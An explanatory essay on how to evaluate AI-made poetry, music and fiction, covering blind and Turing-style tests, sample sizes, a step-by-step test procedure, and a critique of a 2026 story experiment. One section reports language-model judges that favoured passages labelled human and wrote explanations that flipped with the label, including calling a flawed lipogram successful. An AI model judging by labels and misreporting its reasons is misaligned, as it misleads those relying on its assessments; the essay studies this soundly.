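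Colton and Wiggins wanted researchers to tell audiences when a computer made the work, hoping that familiarity would reduce the bias. So far that hasn't clearly happened. The penalty for short texts did not fade over the fifteen months that Raj and colleagues studied, and listeners' interest in AI music fell during 2025. Colton and colleagues also wanted software to explain its work, first with a title, then with a commentary, and eventually in conversation. Few programs could do that in 2014. A chatbot can now write a fluent commentary on any poem, but the commentary may not describe how the poem was written, so it is weaker evidence of creativity than they hoped.

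In *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity*, Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) propose formulas for measuring the value, novelty and surprise of a piece of music without an audience. Because the formulas are applied to a recording, the composer's name can't affect the result. But the researchers haven't yet checked the formulas against listeners' judgements, and they note that existing automatic measures of AI music agree only weakly with what people hear.

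The Lovelace Test relies only on the programmer's judgment. A program passes if its programmer can't explain how it produced its output. Loughran and O'Neill (2016), in *Generative Music Evaluation*, suspect that no program can pass, because a programmer who understands the code can always offer some explanation. Large language models make the test harder to apply. Their developers can explain in general how they work but can't trace how billions of numbers led to one line of a poem, so whether a model passes depends on how detailed an explanation must be.

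### What a blind test leaves out

Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, describe four things researchers can evaluate: the person, the process, the product and the press (the surroundings). A blind test evaluates only the product, by measuring how people respond to the finished work.

Tests that ignore how a work was made can rank the less creative program higher. Colton's team started with a program that filled in poem templates, then had it invent its own templates, devise a standard for judging its poems, and write a commentary on how it had turned a newspaper article into verse. The new version did far more of a poet's job, but its poems were worse. Colton and Wiggins call this the latent heat effect, after the way melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Readers in a blind test would prefer the template-filler's poems, but it would be a mistake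 to conclude that the template-filler is the more creative program.

A blind test can't detect intention. *Evaluation of musical creativity and musical metacreation systems* (Agres, Forth and Wiggins, 2015) reserves the word "creative" for systems that reflect on their own work, but a system that doesn't could produce the same tune. The musician David Soldier recorded children aged two to nine playing instruments they did not know how to play, and five sophisticated adults tried to identify music made this way. They succeeded in five of eight trials, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Chapter 24. Meeting 24, Discussion*, the notes for a course on generative music. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 36% of the time. But the adults' difficulty doesn't show that the children were composing.

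The last omission is range. Pachet and Roy (2015), in *(Manufac) Turing Tests for Music*, point out that a program might produce small variations on a single tune. A listener couldn't detect this from one excerpt, so a convincing test needs many. But listening to a hundred three-minute pieces takes five hours, and Pachet and Roy note that few people want to hear hundreds of them. A researcher can solve this by giving each listener a different small set.

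### Objections to Turing-style tests

In a Turing-style test of art, people try to tell a machine's work from a person's, and the machine passes if they can't. In Alan Turing's original test, the judge held a conversation and could follow up any answer. In a 2009 article in *Computer Music Journal*, Ariza called the musical versions "toy tests". In one kind, a judge gives the same instruction to a person and a machine and compares the results. In the other, the judge only hears finished pieces. According to Loughran and O'Neill, Ariza argued that such tests measure how well people can judge music more than how inventive the programs are.

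The history of these tests supports Ariza. According to the MIT notes, "All executed tests report a win for the computer". The notes describe a 1990 poetry test by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which 16 judges answered 28 questions and got 48% right. More than thirty years later, readers of ChatGPT-3.5's poems got 46.6% right. Kurzweil's program was far cruder than ChatGPT, so a test that gives the two almost the same score is a poor measure of how good either is.

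Loughran and O'Neill object to relying on human judges because, if a machine succeeds only by passing for a person, nobody can discover that it has done something better or stranger than people do. They also describe human judges as prone to prejudice and fatigue. They would prefer a program to use its own rule to choose between works, which need not match human taste as long as it is sensible, defensible and reproducible.

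A program could meet the demand for consistency by always preferring the noisier of two recordings, so a person still has to decide which rules are sensible. Loughran and O'Neill ask whether music judged only by computers would be music for computers, and they concede that human tests will remain common. They insist most firmly that these should not be the only tests. The limits of human judgement matter if a company says its system has gone beyond human art. They matter much less if the claim is that a system writes like a professional, because that claim is a comparison with people.

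Another complaint is that these tests reward imitation. Pease and Colton (2011), in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, note that people can often recognise the work of a child, or of a particular culture, and don't think less of it for that. A machine's art could likewise be obviously machine-made and still good. They would also like to restore the conversation in Turing's version, and suggest asking a program to draw something "warm", to break the rules of Impressionism, or to say which of its paintings is best and why. In 2011 they thought that no defensible version of the test was workable yet. Today's chatbots and image generators can respond to all of these requests, which largely removes that obstacle.

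Pachet and Roy propose other tests that restore interaction. In one, jazz musicians improvise together without seeing each other, try to catch each other out with sudden breaks or changes of tempo, and then guess which players were machines. In another, a system busks in the Paris metro and has to get more passers-by to stop than human buskers do.

Marcus Pearce and Geraint Wiggins, whose work Pease and Colton discuss, offer the strongest defence of blind discrimination. A test that can fail is better than a researcher's own opinion of the music. Their listeners identified machine pieces that were too strange and ones that were too predictable, so the test did not simply reward copying. Most composers, including the great composers of symphonies, also work within a style that somebody else invented. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) reaches a compromise that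 seems right: the test can show that a system meets the basic standard of a particular style, but not that its music is good. For example, listeners might be unable to tell a program's music from that of weak students.

The survey also warns against treating a failure to find a difference as proof that none exists. Suppose listeners can tell AI pieces from human ones 65% of the time, and a researcher collects 30 guesses. About 64% of the time, the result will not differ reliably from chance, and the researcher may announce that the machine has passed. A small, careless test therefore makes the machine more likely to pass. To avoid this, the researcher can set a limit in advance, such as listeners being right less than 55% of the time. If listeners are only guessing, about 620 independent guesses give an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is below the limit.

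### A test, step by step

These criticisms suggest a procedure for testing a claim about AI-made work.

1. State the claim. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced a model that was "good at creative writing". A testable version would name the kind of writing, the people it competes with and the readers who judge it.
2. Fix the selection rule for both sides before anyone makes anything. If the AI's entry is its first answer to each prompt, the human entries can't be the best work of a career. If an editor picks the best of ten AI drafts, the human writers should be able to choose from several drafts too.
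3. Report how many outputs the researchers discarded, and who discarded them. Colton and Wiggins call this the curation coefficient. They imagine a poetry program whose author publishes one poem in a thousand, and say that much of the creative credit then belongs to the author. Press reports usually omit this number.
4. Match the length, genre and brief. A contest can limit itself to one form, as the AI Music Generation Challenge 2022 did with Irish reels, according to *Towards Responsible AI Music* (2025). For music, the same performers should play both sides, since a poor recording can sink a good melody.
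5. Use enough works as well as enough judges.
6. Recruit both ordinary and expert judges, and report their results separately. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers leaned towards AI prose that trained writers rejected by almost three to one. An average of the two would describe neither group.
7. Randomly assign judges to a blind condition, true labels or false labels. Use plain wording, such as "written by a person" and "written by an AI". Don't mention AI to the blind group until they have given their ratings, then ask who they think made each work.
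8. Publish every work, prompt and rating. Haverals and Martin posted all 2,780 human choices and all the AI texts, with placeholders for the Queneau passages, which are under copyright.

Step 7 avoids mentioning AI because people hear what they expect to hear. Loughran and O'Neill describe a listening test in which several music technology students reported hearing synthesised sounds, although every note was a recording of a real instrument.

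Researchers most often neglect step 5. Suppose that stories by the same kind of author differ in their average rating, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. With *n* stories on each side, the margin of error from the choice of stories alone is:

1.96 × 0.4 × √(2/*n*)

With three stories on each side, the margin of error from the choice of stories is 0.64 points. A lead of 0.3 points could easily come from that choice, however many people read the stories. Having an 80% chance of detecting a lead that size would take about 28 stories on each side, each with enough readers to give a precise average.

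To test a claim about the system's creativity, the researchers would also have to save the whole exchange between the system and its users, including instructions, edits and rejected versions, and let judges give the system new requests of the kind Pease and Colton suggest. This would show which decisions the system made and whether it can do the same thing twice, but it wouldn't settle whether the system has intentions.

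### Language models as judges

Hiring hundreds of human judges is expensive, so developers increasingly use model judges, which are language models that score works or choose between them. But in Haverals and Martin's experiment, model judges were more biased than people.

They had thirteen models do the same task as 556 people, choosing which of two passages better matched a named style. In a second study, fourteen models each wrote passages in all thirty styles and judged every model's versions, including their own, against Queneau's, giving 196 pairings of judge and writer. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI passage.

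| | 556 people | 13 models judging GPT-4 | 14 models judging each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| True labels | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| False labels | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Label effect (points) | 13.7 | 34.3 | 25.8 |

The thirteen models showed a label effect 2.5 times as large as people's. All of them favoured the passage labelled as human-written. Cohen's h ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.28 for people. Changing the label to "written by an award-winning AI" made little difference.

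Readers' inattention alone seems unlikely to explain why the labels affected people less than models, which process every word of a prompt. If the labels affected attentive readers as strongly as the models, about 60% of readers would have had to miss them, even though both labels appeared beside every pair. Haverals and Martin think the models learned the preference from human writing about AI and from training that rewards deference to human judgement, but they didn't test this.

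The models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. Barbara Wright's translation of Queneau's Cockney exercise spells the accent phonetically, while GPT-4's version mostly adds slang such as "geezer". The models chose GPT-4's version 9 times out of 39 with true labels and 35 times out of 39 with false labels. Mistral Medium 3 described GPT-4's text as "standard English with occasional slang" when it was correctly labeled, and as "more natural and less forced" when it was credited to a person. Other models had praised the phonetic spelling as authentic, but Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible" when it carried the AI label.

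Labels affected the models' choices even when anyone could check whether a text followed the rule. GPT-4's lipogram was supposed to avoid the letter "e" but used it nine times. The models still chose it in 11 of 38 cases when it was correctly labeled and in 23 of 36 when it was labeled as human-written. GPT-4o Mini wrote that the text succeeded in "effectively omitting" the letter.

In the second study, swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 paired judgements. When both explanations in a pair discussed whether a passage followed the rules, the argument switched sides 30.1% of the time. Arguments about novelty switched 13.1% of the time and arguments about clarity 9.0%. Other language models classified these arguments, so those three percentages are approximate. The models also gave their explanations after choosing, so the explanations show how a model justified a choice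 and may not show what caused it.

For leaderboards that rank models by creative writing, the size of the effect matters. Many of them convert win rates into points on a scale borrowed from chess:

points = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

With true labels, GPT-4's passages won 29.8% of their contests, placing them about 149 points below Queneau. With false labels, they won 64.1%, placing them about 101 points ahead. Swapping the labels moved the same texts by about 250 points, which could easily be more than the gap between neighbouring models on a ranking.

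A leaderboard that hides names from its judges avoids the direct effect of naming the writer. It still has to remove phrases that give the writer away, such as "Here is the rewritten version", which Haverals and Martin cut. A recognisable chatbot style might also act as a label, though their experiment can't show that. They cite other known biases, including favouring long answers, answers in a certain position, and answers by models from the same family as the judge.

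Model judges can also disagree with people. For the science fiction exercise, models chose GPT-4's version in 30 of 38 blind comparisons, while people chose it in 15 of 30. The averages across all thirty styles are similar despite such differences, so leaderboard designers should check model judges against human readers for each style.

Some developers hope that detailed marking schemes will make model judges more reliable. Rossignol and colleagues note that the data companies Scale AI and Mercor have published tests in which experts write the criteria and a language model applies them. The lipogram result suggests that this won't be enough when the judge can see the maker's name. If a simple program can check a criterion, for example by counting the letter "e", it should do so instead of the model. For other criteria, the leaderboard can run each comparison twice with the names swapped and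 publish how often the verdict changes. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently, and this check would be a cheap way to find out.

### Testing a headline from August 2026

In August 2026, news sites around the world reported Sears and Weisberg's experiment with six short stories. TIME put the result in its headline, *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026). The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал went further in *Не такая уж ерунда* (2026), reporting that people like AI texts more than the work of professional authors. That claim is about professional standards, so it is a good one to test with the procedure.

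The experiment handled labels well because the researchers varied the stated author separately from the real one. 24 Канал calls the experiment a blind test in its headline, but readers who were told who wrote a story weren't in a blind condition. In the headline of *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, Darth Sahara (2026) also wrongly claims that ChatGPT won only while readers didn't know the author. ChatGPT's stories led by 6% for quality and 8% for engagement, while a human label added only about 3%. CNN Indonesia's *Studi* (2026) correctly reported that people found the AI stories more engaging and valued work more when they thought a person wrote it.

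The experiment's weak point is its choice of stories. According to *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (新京报 [Beijing News], 2026), ChatGPT generated its three stories from the three human ones. This matches the two sides well, but it leaves only three pairs. If each version were equally likely to win, ChatGPT's would still win all three pairs one time in eight. Because ChatGPT started with stories that people had already thought of, the experiment also can't show that it invents better ones. Judging its typical writing would also require knowing how many drafts it produced for each story and who chose among them.

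The judges were ordinary online readers. Their opinions are good evidence of what such readers enjoy, but testing a claim about professional writing also requires trained judges.

| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Online readers rated these three ChatGPT stories above these three human ones | Yes |
| The same readers would still prefer them with accurate labels | Probably, by about half as much |
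| A human label raises a story's rating | Yes, by about 3% here, and other experiments agree |
| AI fiction is more engaging than human fiction | Not shown, because there were only three stories on each side |
| ChatGPT writes better than professional authors | Not shown, because three authors can't represent a profession and no experts judged |
| ChatGPT is more creative than the human authors | Not tested, because it worked from their stories |

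A report by the news agency dpa, carried by the Arizona Daily Star, presented the research as a sign that people can't tell AI writing from their own. Testing that requires asking readers to guess who wrote unlabelled stories, not to rate stories after being told who supposedly wrote them.

Using more stories would help most and wouldn't require more readers. About 30 people would read each story if Sears and Weisberg divided the same 1,682 people among 28 stories on each side. If stories differ as much as assumed earlier, and the typical spread between readers is 1.4 points, the chance of detecting a general lead of 0.3 points would rise from about one in ten to nearly two in three.
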